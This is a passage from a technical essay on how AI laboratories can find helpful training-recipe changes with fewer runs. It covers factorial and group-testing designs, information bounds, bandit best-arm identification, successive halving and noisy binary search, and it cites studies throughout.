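To find out which ten help, the laboratory can switch on a random half of the list. The number of helpful changes among those 500 averages five and has a variance of 2.48. Each helpful change lowers the loss by one standard deviation of the noise, so *S*/σ² is also 2.48 and the ceiling is 0.90 bits. The table gives the ceiling for runs that combine different numbers of changes. The last column gives the fewest runs that could identify all ten if the laboratory plans every run in advance.

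| Changes switched on | Most the run can reveal (bits) | With the noise halved (bits) | Minimum runs at ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0071 | 0.028 | 10,949 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.24 | 1,153 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 170 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 1.72 | 87 |

The ceiling rises 126-fold between the rows, even though the models, the noise and the compute per run stay the same. With 43 combined runs, about half the minimum of 87, the laboratory would name the wrong set at least 49% of the time. If it accepts being wrong one time in ten, the minimum falls to 77. An adaptive plan could in principle need fewer than 87 runs, but no plan can need fewer than 34. This is because the number of helpful changes in a run lies between zero and ten, so its variance cannot exceed 25 and a run can reveal at most 2.35 bits.

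These are lower bounds, but 1,024 runs should be enough if the laboratory uses a factorial experiment, which varies several things at once in a balanced way. The laboratory would turn each change on in half of the runs and off in the other half, balancing the other changes between the two halves. It would then estimate a change's effect by subtracting one half's average loss from the other's. Every run contributes to all 1,000 estimates, and the standard error (the typical error of an estimate) is 2σ/√1,024, or 0.0006. The gap is 16 times larger, so the laboratory would almost certainly find all ten.

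If the laboratory planned all its runs in advance and tested one change per run, it would have to repeat each change about 50 times, or 50,000 runs in total, to have a 97% chance of naming all ten correctly. By combining changes, it could actually achieve a roughly fiftyfold reduction in runs, at least if the effects are additive.

The laboratory can probably manage with far fewer than 1,024 combined runs. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), a review, describes "supersaturated" designs, which have fewer runs than changes to test, such as 21 changes in 12 runs. These designs seem to work when only a few changes matter and those have large effects. The laboratory's list meets the first condition but not really the second, since each useful effect is only as large as the noise. By comparison, *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) simulates lists of 40 to 200 candidates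 whose largest effects are well above the noise.

### When the test only says yes or no

The best number of changes to combine depends on what the test measures. In group testing, which began with medical tests on pooled samples, the result shows only whether a pool contains at least one positive item. A random half of the laboratory's list would nearly always contain a helpful change, so a yes-or-no test on it would reveal almost nothing. A pool of about 70 is much more informative because it has an even chance of containing at least one.

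*The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) traces the comparison between group testing and sending messages over a noisy line to work by Malyutov and co-authors in the 1970s. The set of positive items is the message, and each test transmits part of it. A noisy group test cannot give more information than the capacity of the matching line. If a yes-or-no test gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, *Group Testing* (2019) puts the limit at 1 − *h*(*q*) bits per test, where *h*(*q*) is the entropy of an event with that probability. At an error rate of 11%, each test gives at most half a bit. A formula in *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) then implies that finding ten positive items among 1,000 almost without error takes at least 133 tests.

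Jakobsen and Weinstein apply pooling to the search for active molecules. If one molecule in a large set is active and the chemist knows nothing else, no strategy for testing them individually beats testing them in random order. Jakobsen and Weinstein simulated a search through 65,536 short DNA sequences, in which only the target and its one-letter variants could be active. Each round tested 12 mixtures. With very low noise, their pooling method typically found the target in 2 rounds. With ten times the noise, it took between 4 and 5. With a hundred times the noise, it usually failed to find the target within 100 rounds, and so did the methods that tested sequences individually.

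Noise is especially damaging when testing mixtures of molecules, because mixing dilutes the signal. The test measures average activity, so each active molecule contributes less when the mixture contains more molecules. Changes to a training recipe need not dilute each other this way. A better learning rate helps just as much when the laboratory also changes the data filter, unless the two changes interact.

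### More precise runs or more runs

The laboratory can halve its noise by repeating a run four times with new seeds and averaging the results, but this takes four times the compute. For a run with 500 changes, averaging raises the most the result can reveal only from 0.90 to 1.72 bits. Four different combined runs could reveal up to 3.60 bits for the same compute. Identifying all ten helpful changes would take at least 46 averaged runs, which use as much compute as 184 ordinary ones.

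Repeating a single-change test can reveal almost as much information as testing different changes once each. Four repeats of one test can reveal up to 0.0280 bits, and single tests of four different changes up to 0.0284. This helps explain why testing 250 ideas four times each was worth so much more to the laboratory than testing all 1,000 once. The repeated tests gave up very little information and produced some results strong enough to act on.

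When the signal is weak compared with the noise, information grows almost in proportion to compute, whether the laboratory uses the extra compute for repeats or new runs. When the signal is strong, getting each extra bit from a run means roughly quadrupling the run's compute.

A laboratory that tests one change at a time could get over a hundred times as much information per run by designing better runs, because the results of its current tests are almost certain beforehand. Once it tests many changes together, noise limits it to 0.90 bits per run under a plan fixed in advance, and better design cannot raise that limit. Without noise, a run with 500 changes would reveal about 2.7 bits, the entropy of the number of helpful changes in it, which is only three times as much.

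Most real choices offer a much smaller gain than the long list does, because there are fewer candidates and more of them work. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five published changes to a small language model by training 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two random seeds each. Four of the five changes lowered the loss on average, by between 0.019 and 0.098, while the noise between repeats was about 0.004. Every estimate used all 32 runs. Dividing the runs equally between the baseline and each change on its own would have taken three times as many runs for the same precision, so the reduction was useful but far less than a hundredfold.

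### Changes that interact or do harm

The calculations for combined runs assume that effects add up, which is only roughly true in real training recipes. Sengupta found that the large gains mostly combined, but some smaller interactions appeared again in the repeated runs. One of the largest was between Muon, a method for updating the model's weights, and a hybrid design that replaces most of the attention layers. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and 0.038 with it. That difference of about 0.025 is larger than the average benefit of one of the other changes.

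That estimate has its own ambiguity, called aliasing. Sengupta trained only half of the combinations, so the joint effect of Muon and the hybrid can't be distinguished from the joint effect of the other three changes. Repeating the same runs doesn't help, because separating the two effects requires training some of the missing combinations.

Other studies found larger departures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reversed improvements to a small modern model one at a time to measure how much training compute each one saves. Multiplying the separate savings for four of the improvements predicted that the four together would make training 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. For a longer list that included the move from an older type of network, the prediction was 21.7 and the measured figure 7.9. They suggest that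 a modern model with one outdated part may work badly because its parts no longer fit together, which makes each improvement look more important than it is.

Interactions can also differ between kinds of model. *OmniOpt* (2026) reports two refinements to Muon whose benefits partly add up on standard models. On another architecture, each still helps alone, but the benefits no longer add up.

Learning about interactions takes more runs. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) shows that in a trial of two treatments, allowing for an interaction makes the standard error of each treatment's own effect √2 times as large, so the trial needs twice as many patients for the same precision. The laboratory's list has 499,500 pairs of changes. If ten of those pairs interact, identifying them would take another 167.5 bits, more than twice the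 information needed to find the ten helpful changes. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) argues that in commercial experiments on digital products, it is often hard to justify assuming that only a few interactions matter.

However, interactions are also a problem for anyone who tests one change at a time. In Sengupta's study, adding an attention gate to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019, but averaged over the combinations, it had almost no effect. Someone who tested the gate only on the baseline would have expected a benefit that mostly disappears in a better recipe.

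One compromise is to test changes one at a time and then check them together. *Apertus* (2025) did this for the open language model of the same name. It tested the main design choices separately on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then combined the successful ones in a model with 3 billion. The combined model reached the baseline's final loss with 30% to 40% less training data. The final check shows that the changes work together, but not whether each one still helps.

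Harmful changes are a bigger problem for very large combinations. Suppose that any one of ten useless changes in the laboratory's list would make a run fail completely. A run with 500 random changes would survive about one time in a thousand. The best number to combine falls to about 70. Roughly half the runs of that size survive, and a run can reveal about 0.17 bits on average about the helpful changes, still about 24 times as much as a single-change run.

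### One run gives many measurements

The laboratory gets a loss for every stage of a training run and can score the finished model on hundreds of tests. If these were independent measurements of the same signal, a single run could reveal much more than 0.90 bits. With 100 such measurements, the noise formula would give a limit of 3.98 bits, but the run could reveal at most 2.7 bits, because that is the signal's entropy.

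But one random seed affects the whole run, so the errors in its measurements tend to rise and fall together. If *k* measurements of the same signal each have noise σ, and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, their average has noise variance

σ² (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*)

With a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of measurements removes only a fifth of the noise variance. The ceiling for the run with 500 changes then rises from 0.90 to 1.02 bits.

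Correlated errors can also be useful. If the laboratory has another measurement that shares much of the noise but isn't affected by the changes, it can use that measurement to estimate the noise and subtract it. With a correlation of 0.8, this removes 64% of the noise variance and raises the ceiling to 1.49 bits. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) gives a general formula that covers both cases when the signal and noise are Gaussian and the measurements depend linearly on the unknowns. The formula replaces the two variances in the ceiling with matrices that also record how the measurements vary together.

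Comparing runs that share a random seed uses the same idea, but the sharing can fail unnoticed. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a comparison of two model designs with the same seed. Because the program built the two models in different orders, 53 of their 140 shared blocks of weights started with different values. The study had estimated a large interaction of −0.69 between the design and the training data. When the researchers copied the starting weights from one model to the other, the estimate became +0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

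Taking many measurements from each run is most valuable when they answer different questions. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of 50,000 training images. This is combined testing, with each training image as a "change" that is on in half of the runs. For each test image, they fitted a model that adds up the effects of the training images, and its predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual average results. They used the same classifiers for all 10,000 test images, so they didn't need new runs for each one.

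Even so, the researchers used 300,000 runs, six for every training image whose effect they wanted to estimate. Measuring thousands of test images let them answer more questions with the same runs, but did not reduce the number of runs each question needed. A laboratory that cares about a single overall score gains less from extra measurements, because most of them are about the same question.

### Bits that change no decision

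The ceiling includes information about everything that affects the signal, even things the laboratory doesn't need to know. Doumbouya and colleagues call such an unknown a nuisance parameter. Suppose ten of the useless changes actually raise the loss by 0.01 each. They make the results of combined runs vary more, but in the first combined run their effect acts as additional noise, so the most that run can reveal about which changes help falls from 0.90 bits to about 0.39.

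The laboratory may also need less than 77.8 bits. Scarlett and Cevher also give a version of Fano's inequality for approximate answers, which divides the number of hypotheses by the number that would count as close enough. If the laboratory will accept a list of ten that includes at least eight of the helpful changes, it needs 53.4 bits, or at least 60 combined runs. If it wants to find only one helpful change, it needs 6.6 bits, or at least 8 combined runs.

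But a laboratory can collect many bits before it has reason to act. Suppose the first combined run showed, without any noise, that seven of the ten helpful changes were among the 500 it switched on. The probability that a given change helps would rise from 1% to 1.4% for those 500 and fall to 0.6% for the others, and the laboratory still wouldn't adopt any of them. A single-change run, by contrast, occasionally justifies adopting a change at once. Combined runs become valuable only when the laboratory does enough of them to single out particular changes, so a laboratory that might run out of compute halfway through has reason to prefer smaller combinations.

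## How many runs it takes to find the best option

Bandit theory gives a more direct way than information theory to count the runs needed to find the best option. In a bandit problem, an experimenter repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and can learn an arm's average payoff only by trying it. In AI research, the arms might be candidate training recipes, and each try is a run that returns a noisy score.

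### Earning while learning, or just learning

A doctor choosing between two treatments wants as many patients as possible to recover, including those treated while the doctor is still learning which treatment works. A company comparing two versions of its website may instead accept some lost sales during a short trial to find out which version to use afterwards. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017) review the theory of both goals in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*.

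Regret is the total payoff the doctor loses compared with always choosing the best arm. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any method that does well on every problem must keep returning to the worse arms. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, the number of times it tries an arm that is worse by Δ eventually grows at least as fast as (2σ²/Δ²) ln *T*, where *T* is the total number of tries. If Δ is a third of σ, the formula gives about 166 of the first 10,000 tries and 249 of the first million. Kaufmann and Garivier warn that the result holds only in the limit, although practitioners often treat it as a minimum that applies from the start.

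Research is usually closer to the website trial. Training a bad recipe takes about as much compute as training a good one, and a poor score does no further harm because nobody has to use the resulting model. The goal is to choose the best recipe at the end, which is called best-arm identification. Methods designed to keep regret low are bad at this because they try the worse arms too rarely to provide much information about them. Conversely, Kaufmann and Garivier report that, for two arms with normally distributed noise, experimenting first and then committing to one arm leads to at least twice the regret of the best method for keeping regret low. That matters if a company is experimenting on its paying users, but much less if it is training small models that it will delete.

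### Ruling out every other world

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, worked out how many runs best-arm identification takes. Call a complete list of the arms' true averages a world, and suppose a method names the best arm correctly at least 95% of the time in every world. If arm A is best in the actual world, the method must name A at least 95% of the time there and at most 5% of the time in any world where another arm is best. The method's answer depends only on the results of its runs, so those results must differ enough between the actual world and each of those other worlds to produce such different answers. The experimenter must therefore collect enough evidence to rule out every world in which A is not the best arm.

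With normal noise, a run on arm *a* provides on average

*d*(*μₐ*, *λₐ*) = (*μₐ* − *λₐ*)² / (2σ²)

units of evidence against a world in which the arm's average is *λₐ* instead of its true value *μₐ*. (One unit is about 1.44 bits.) If *Nₐ* is the expected number of runs on arm *a* and δ is the error rate the experimenter will accept, then every rival world must satisfy

Σ *Nₐ* *d*(*μₐ*, *λₐ*) ≥ (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ)

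At 5% error the right-hand side is 2.65.

The experimenter controls only how to divide the runs among the arms. For any division, some rival world is the hardest to rule out, and the best division makes the evidence against that world as large as possible. If *wₐ* is the share of runs on arm *a*, the most evidence that a run can provide on average against the hardest world is

1/*T*\* = max*_w* min*_λ* Σ *wₐ* *d*(*μₐ*, *λₐ*)

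and at 5% error the expected number of runs is at least 2.65 *T*\*. Unlike the expected information gain, this calculation uses no prior. It applies to any method that has to work whatever the true averages are, including one that chooses each run after seeing the earlier results.

### Two options and a small gap

Suppose a laboratory is comparing two recipes whose true scores differ by Δ, a third of the noise σ. The hardest alternative to rule out is that the recipes are almost tied but in the opposite order. Each recipe's average would then differ from its true value by only Δ/2, so a run provides (Δ/2)²/(2σ²), or Δ²/(8σ²), units of evidence against that alternative. *T*\* is the reciprocal, 8σ²/Δ², which is 72, and the laboratory needs at least 191 runs on average.

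If the laboratory knows the size of the gap in advance and only has to find out which recipe is ahead, it can ignore near-ties and rule out only the cases where the other recipe is ahead by the full Δ. In the nearest of these, the two averages are swapped, so each has moved by Δ instead of Δ/2. Evidence grows with the square of this distance, so each run provides four times as much, and the minimum drops by 143 runs, to about 48.

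Knowing one recipe's average score has the same effect. If the laboratory has run its baseline so often that it knows the average almost exactly, it can spend every run on the new recipe. In the closest alternative it has to rule out, the new recipe's average differs from its true value by the full Δ, so the minimum is again 48 runs, even if the laboratory doesn't know the gap.

Nobody knows the gap exactly before testing a real idea. However, a laboratory may not care about very small differences. Kaufmann and Garivier describe a version of the problem in which any arm within a margin ε of the best counts as correct. A laboratory that accepts this margin can stop when two recipes look almost equal, instead of using thousands of runs to tell them apart.

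The minimum number of runs depends less on the error rate than on the gap or the noise. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% raises the minimum from 191 runs to 324. At a 5% error rate, halving the gap raises it to 763, and halving the noise lowers it to 48. To get below these numbers, an experimenter would have to reduce the noise, find ideas with larger effects, or use prior knowledge to rule out some of the worlds.

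### Track-and-Stop

The formula for *T*\* also gives the best share of runs for each arm, but these shares depend on the true averages, which are unknown. After each run, Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop method estimates every arm's average, calculates the shares that would be best if those estimates were correct, and next tries the arm furthest behind its share. But if an arm has had fewer than roughly √*t* of the *t* runs so far, the method tries that arm instead. Without this rule, an unlucky early result could make a good arm look so bad that the method never returned to it.

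The method stops when the results are sufficiently more probable in its estimated world than in any world with a different best arm. The required ratio of probabilities rises slowly with the number of runs, because checking after every run creates more chances to be misled. As the permitted error rate approaches zero, the average number of runs approaches the lower bound, so in that limit no method that works in every world can use fewer runs on average.

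Garivier and Kaufmann simulated four arms that succeed 50%, 45%, 43% and 40% of the time, allowing a 10% chance of choosing the wrong arm. Track-and-Stop took 4,052 tries on average, compared with 8,437 and 9,590 for two earlier methods. The lower bound for this problem is about 1,740 tries, less than half of what Track-and-Stop used. Some of the excess may be unavoidable, because the bound isn't guaranteed to be attainable at a 10% error rate.

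Much of the improvement came from the stopping rule. A "racing" method tries all the remaining arms equally and drops any that fall too far behind. With the same kind of test for dropping an arm, it needed 4,516 tries, only 11% more than Track-and-Stop. In a second problem, where one arm was well ahead of four similar ones, racing needed 3,078 tries and Track-and-Stop needed 1,406. Racing does badly there because it has to try the last two arms equally, when the leader should get more of the tries.

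### The cost of near-rivals

With more than two arms, *T*\* usually has no simple formula, but for normal noise Garivier and Kaufmann show that it lies between

Σ 2σ²/Δₐ² and twice that sum,

where Δₐ is how far arm *a* is behind the best one. (The best arm itself counts as having the smallest gap.) An arm three times as far behind adds only a ninth as much to the sum, so most of the cost comes from the arms that are nearly as good as the winner.

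If nine of ten recipes trail the best by a third of the noise's standard deviation, finding the best with a 5% chance of error takes at least about 763 runs. Dividing the runs equally would take at least 954, so the best allocation saves only a fifth. If only one recipe is that close and the other eight trail by a full standard deviation, the minimum drops to 236, while equal division still needs 954. The best allocation then gives about 40% of the runs to each of the two leaders and between 2% and 3% to each of the others. Comparing the two leaders alone would take 191 runs, so the eight weak recipes add only 45.

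Good allocation therefore saves a lot when most options are clearly bad, and little when they are all close. Most researchers already stop testing recipes that are doing badly, so they get part of the fourfold saving in the second example anyway. When all the options are close, the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the best one, so a laboratory should probably just pick one and stop testing.

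### When good ideas are rare

Ten of the laboratory's 1,000 ideas are equally good, so it doesn't need to find a single best arm, and at first it may want only one idea that works. Jamieson, Haas and Recht study this problem in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (2016), using an infinite bag of coins, a few of which are "heavy", meaning they come up heads more often. The player tries to find one heavy coin in as few flips as possible, deciding after each flip whether to flip the same coin again or take a new one. One application is hiring good workers for online labelling tasks, where the employer can judge workers only by giving them tasks.

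Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, prove a lower bound with explicit constants. When good ideas are rare and the gap is small compared with the noise, it is roughly

(1 / hit rate) × (2σ²/Δ²)

The experimenter has to try about 1/(hit rate) ideas to find a good one, and needs about 2σ²/Δ² runs to dismiss each useless one, where σ is the noise and Δ is the gap. If the gap is large compared with the noise, one run is enough to dismiss an idea, but the experimenter still has to try just as many ideas. The table gives the minimum average number of runs needed to find one good idea with at most a 5% chance of being wrong, assuming the experimenter knows the hit rate, the gap and the baseline.

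| Hit rate | Noise equal to the gap | Noise three times the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 194 |
| 1% | 179 | 1,612 |
| 0.1% | 1,718 | 15,462 |

The laboratory's list has a hit rate of 1% and noise equal to the gap, so it needs at least 179 runs. About 169 of these go to finding a promising candidate, and most of the rest to confirming it. The length of the list hardly matters except through its effect on the hit rate. The laboratory would need about ten times as many runs if agents added 9,000 useless ideas to the list, and about an eighth as many if better knowledge raised the hit rate to 10%.

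*Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (Chandrasekaran and Karp, 2012) proves that a simple rule is optimal for coins when the player knows the hit rate and the gap. The player always flips the coin currently most likely to be heavy, and stops when that probability is high enough. An untouched coin is always available, so the player puts a coin aside as soon as it is less likely to be heavy than a new one.

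For the laboratory, the same rule means dropping an idea as soon as its average measured improvement falls below 0.005, half the gap. An idea whose results average 0.01 reaches a 95% probability of being helpful after about 15 runs. The laboratory would need roughly 360 runs on average to find a helpful change this way, about twice the lower bound. It would test about 180 ideas and drop about 70% of the useless ones after a single run.

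Under this rule, the laboratory also discards nearly half of the useful ideas it tries, because their early results happen to be poor. This is the best policy when there are plenty of other ideas and the laboratory needs only one. A researcher who tests every idea thoroughly will find fewer good ones with the same compute. Malloy and colleagues describe a similar practice in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where astronomers measure a given star and frequency up to five times but move on as soon as one measurement falls below a threshold.

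An experimenter who doesn't know the hit rate or the gap can use a method from Jamieson and colleagues that needs more runs than if both were known, but only by logarithmic factors. The method works through pairs of guesses for the two values, from rare ideas with large effects to common ideas with small ones, choosing the pairs so that each takes about the same number of runs to check. If it finds nothing, it doubles the number of runs allowed and starts again. But an experimenter who knows neither the hit rate nor the average result of a useless idea, and who commits to a small fixed number of runs per idea, needs a total number of runs that grows with the square of σ²/(hit rate × Δ²). With so few runs on each idea, a mixture of many useless ideas and a few slightly better ones looks almost the same as a single kind of idea with a slightly higher average. The laboratory avoids some of this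 difficulty because it knows its baseline well.

All these numbers assume that a run on one idea provides no information about the others. A run that combines many changes can provide information about all of them, so finding one helpful change might in principle take as few as 8 combined runs, compared with at least 179 single-change runs.

### Tuning settings that vary smoothly

Runs also provide information about each other when the options are settings on a continuous scale, such as a learning rate or the share of code in the training data. Two nearby learning rates usually give similar results, so the laboratory doesn't have to test every possible value. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, calculate how much this helps. The experimenter can vary *d* settings, sees noisy scores and has to report a combination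 whose true score is within ε of the best. The number of runs must grow at least in proportion to

(σ²/ε²) × (ln(*B*/ε))^(*d*/2) for extremely smooth surfaces, and

(σ²/ε²) × (*B*/ε)^(*d*/ν) for rougher ones.

*B* limits how large and uneven the surface can be, and ν measures its smoothness, with higher values meaning smoother.

The proof uses a surface that is nearly flat except for one bump of height 2ε, which could be in any of many places. A run far from the bump reveals almost nothing about where it is. The smoothness limit prevents the bump from being very narrow, but a low bump can be narrower than a high one, so there are more places it could be when ε is small. If it could be in 1/*w* places along one setting, it could be in (1/*w*)^*d* places when there are *d* settings. The experimenter is in effect looking for a rare good idea again, with a hit rate that shrinks exponentially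 as the number of settings grows.

The table shows how many times larger the bound becomes when the experimenter wants to get twice as close to the best score. The middle column starts from *B*/ε = 100, and the last uses ν = 2.5.

| Settings | Extremely smooth surface | Rougher surface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 64 |
| 20 | 16 | 1,024 |

Most of the increase in runs comes from noise when there is a single setting, because halving ε quadruples the number of runs needed to measure a difference of size ε, but almost all of the increase comes from searching when there are 20 settings and the surface is rougher.

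These are worst cases, though, and the best settings for a real training recipe probably don't sit in one isolated spot. If the loss is a quadratic function of ten settings, it has only 66 unknown coefficients, and the experimenter can estimate those from runs almost anywhere. If only two of twenty settings matter much, and the experimenter knows which two, the problem is two-dimensional. The bound therefore shows that when there are many settings, an experimenter depends on the loss surface having some helpful structure beyond smoothness. Scarlett and colleagues also give only growth rates, without constants, so their formulas can't predict the number of runs needed for a particular problem.

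### Successive halving

Laboratories often need a rule that is easy to follow and requires no knowledge of the gaps. Successive halving, which papers on bandits usually call sequential halving, is one of the most common. *Box Thirding* (2026) sets out the version that Zohar Karnin and colleagues proposed in 2013. In its usual form it works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂ *K* rounds, where *K* is the number of options.
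2. In each round, test all the remaining options equally often.
3. Keep the better half and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until one option is left.

Each round has half as many options as the one before, so each remaining option gets twice as many runs. *Trajectory-Aware Best-Arm Identification for Local Search Allocation in Bayesian Optimization and Beyond* (2026) points out that the winner receives 1/(2 log₂ *K*) of the budget, because it shares the last round with only one other option. With 1,000 options that is about 5%, compared with 0.1% under equal division.

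Suppose the laboratory with 1,000 ideas spends about 1,000 runs on each round. It tests every idea once, then the best 500 twice, the best 250 four times, and so on. After seven rounds and about 7,000 runs it has eight ideas left, and on average about seven of them are helpful. If it had instead tested all 1,000 ideas seven times each and kept the top eight, only about five would be helpful.

Most of the losses happen early. A helpful idea has a 16% chance of being eliminated in the first round, after a single run, and an 8% chance of being eliminated in the second if it gets that far. After the fourth round there is almost no risk. This suggests that a laboratory trying to keep as many helpful ideas as possible should put more of its budget into the early rounds. When only the single best option counts, it can be better to put more into the later rounds. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*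 (2026) studies a related method that drops one option at a time, and its improved schedule moves more of the budget to the final phases, when the options closest to the best one remain.

If several options are good and one is enough, the laboratory can start from a random subset. *Clustering Items through Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses successive halving in this way. A smaller subset leaves more runs for each option, so the laboratory can detect smaller differences between them, but it's more likely to contain no good option. Laboratories also use successive halving to stop unpromising training runs early, and how well that works depends on how well an early score predicts the final one.

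### When the number of runs is fixed in advance

Track-and-Stop can continue until the evidence is strong enough, but a laboratory usually has a fixed amount of compute for the quarter and has to choose a recipe from whatever results it has when that runs out. Researchers call this the fixed-budget problem, and the goal is to minimize the chance of choosing the wrong recipe.

The case of two options with normal noise is fully solved. Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, reports that if the noise is equal and known, the best plan for large budgets is to divide the runs equally, without adapting to the results. If the gap between two recipes is a third of the noise, 98 runs divided this way give a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. The minimum of 191 is higher because it applies to methods that guarantee 95% accuracy whatever the gap. If the true gap is half as large, the 98-run plan picks the wrong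 recipe about 20% of the time, and the laboratory gets no warning. A method with the 95% guarantee would continue the runs when the results were close.

With more options, the theory is much less simple. In the setting Track-and-Stop addresses, one method is the best possible on every problem in the limit, so each problem has a definite difficulty, *T*\*. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, asked whether the same is true for a fixed budget. He proved that if such a difficulty exists, it must match the performance of an experimenter who already knows the true averages and divides the runs in the best fixed proportions. He also showed that with enough options, no single method achieves this on every problem, so no such difficulty exists. This is true even with two options if the results are successes and failures instead of scores with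 normal noise.

The best division of runs among the options depends on their unknown averages, and estimating those averages uses runs from the same budget. A method that assumes there is one close rival, or many, will do well when the assumption is right. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that reducing a method's errors on one problem may increase them on another. In 2022, Qin listed as an open question whether any other method always does at least as well as equal division.

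The missing theory matters less for the size of the gains than it might seem. Alexandra Carpentier and Andrea Locatelli proved in 2016 that the fixed-budget problem can be harder by a factor of about log *K*. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) states their result as a limit on the chance of error, which can fall no faster than roughly exp(−*T*/(*H* log *K*)), where *T* is now the budget and *H* is a measure of difficulty similar to the sum over near-rivals. Successive halving comes close to this rate. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the fixed-budget problem is no harder than the one Track-and-Stop solves. For 1,000 options, the natural logarithm is about 7. A factor of 7 is small compared with the differences that come from the hit rate or the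 gap, but it is large enough to matter to a laboratory, and the unknown constants could make it larger or smaller.

A laboratory that states a prior can, in principle, avoid the need for a method that is best in every world. It needs only the method with the lowest average chance of error over the worlds it considers likely, and that method always exists. But finding it takes full planning, which is rarely practical for a long list of ideas, and the method can choose poorly if the prior is wrong.

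## What choosing runs one after another adds

A laboratory that sees each result before choosing the next run can skip runs that earlier results have made pointless. But this takes more time, because a run can't start until the runs it depends on have finished. Adaptive design can cut the number of runs a hundredfold or barely at all, depending on the problem.

### Finding a threshold

Adaptive design works best when the laboratory is looking for a threshold. Suppose training is stable at low learning rates and fails above some unknown value. The laboratory is considering 1,024 learning rates, knows that the lowest works, and wants the highest that does. If it halves the range with each run, it finds the answer in ten runs, while a plan fixed in advance needs 1,023.

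This large gain depends on what a single run can test. *Adaptivity provably helps* (Dutta and Grover, 2016) studies the search for one item among *N* when a test can cover any subset of the candidates. A fixed plan then needs no more tests than bisection. For example, the experimenter can number 1,024 candidates in binary and run ten tests, each covering the candidates with a 1 in a different digit position. The results give the item's number. These tests cover 5,120 candidates in total, compared with 1,023 for bisection. A laboratory looking for one helpful change could use such a plan, because a run can switch on any subset of the changes on the laboratory's list. It couldn't do this with learning rates, because each run tests only one.

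### When the answers are unreliable

Near the threshold, a run may fail or survive by luck. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) traces the noisy version of the problem to Alfréd Rényi and notes that a good solution came from Horstein's work on sending messages over a noisy line. Burnashev and Zigangirov proved in the 1970s that a version of Horstein's method is close to the best possible.

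The method starts by giving every candidate the same probability. It then tests the value that has half the probability on each side. If 11% of answers are wrong, it multiplies the probabilities on the side the result points to by 1.78 and those on the other side by 0.22, then finds the new midpoint. A wrong answer therefore adds a few runs but never rules out the true value.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, quote the average number of runs this takes. With *n* candidates, a fraction *q* of wrong answers and a permitted error rate δ, it is at most

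[log₂ *n* + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − *q*)/*q*)] / (1 − *h*(*q*))

The denominator is the maximum number of bits that one noisy yes-or-no answer can provide. With 1,024 learning rates, 11% of answers wrong and a 5% chance of misplacing the threshold, the formula gives 35 runs for the adaptive plan. A fixed plan needs at least three runs at every value, or 3,069 in total, to be 95% reliable wherever the threshold is. Noise about triples the number of runs each plan needs, so the adaptive plan keeps most of its advantage.

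An engineer can get much of this gain without any probability theory by repeating each test a few times, taking the majority answer and then halving the candidates as usual. In Gretta and Price's experiments with a billion candidates, this simple repetition used 2.3 times as many tests as their more sophisticated method. They also estimate that the better of two earlier methods, whose number of tests grows more slowly in theory, would need fewer tests than simple repetition only on lists longer than about 10 to the power of 100 billion.

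Gretta and Price's method also works when the chance of failure rises gradually, which is more realistic for learning rates. Two neighbouring values may then be almost impossible to tell apart, so the laboratory has to accept an approximate answer. Finding a learning rate with a chance of failure within ten percentage points of 50% would take roughly 340 runs.

### Why adapting gains little on the hardest lists

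Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011) prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* that adaptation does not always help just as much when only a few changes in a long list are helpful. They call the belief that it does a "folk theorem"; the reasoning behind it is that a fixed plan spends nearly all its effort on useless items.

They consider *n* unknown effects, of which all but about *k* are zero. Each measurement returns a weighted sum of the effects plus noise. The squares of the weights can add up to at most one, so the experimenter can measure one effect at full strength or many effects faintly. After *m* measurements, the experimenter estimates every effect. For the hardest lists, the average squared error is at least proportional to

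(*k*/*m*) σ² log(*n*/*k*) for a fixed plan, and

(*k*/*m*) σ² for an adaptive one.

Adaptation can therefore reduce the squared error by a factor of at most about log(*n*/*k*), ignoring constants. With ten helpful changes among 1,000, the logarithm is 4.6.

An experimenter might hope for much more by using half the measurements to find the helpful changes and the other half to measure only those. This would reduce the error about a hundredfold if the first half succeeded. But the experimenter can't concentrate on the right changes before knowing which they are, and finding out may take the whole budget. If every nonzero effect is *μ* times the noise, the average number of changes that any plan wrongly classifies as helpful or useless is at least

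*k* (1 − (*μ*/2) √(*m*/*n*))

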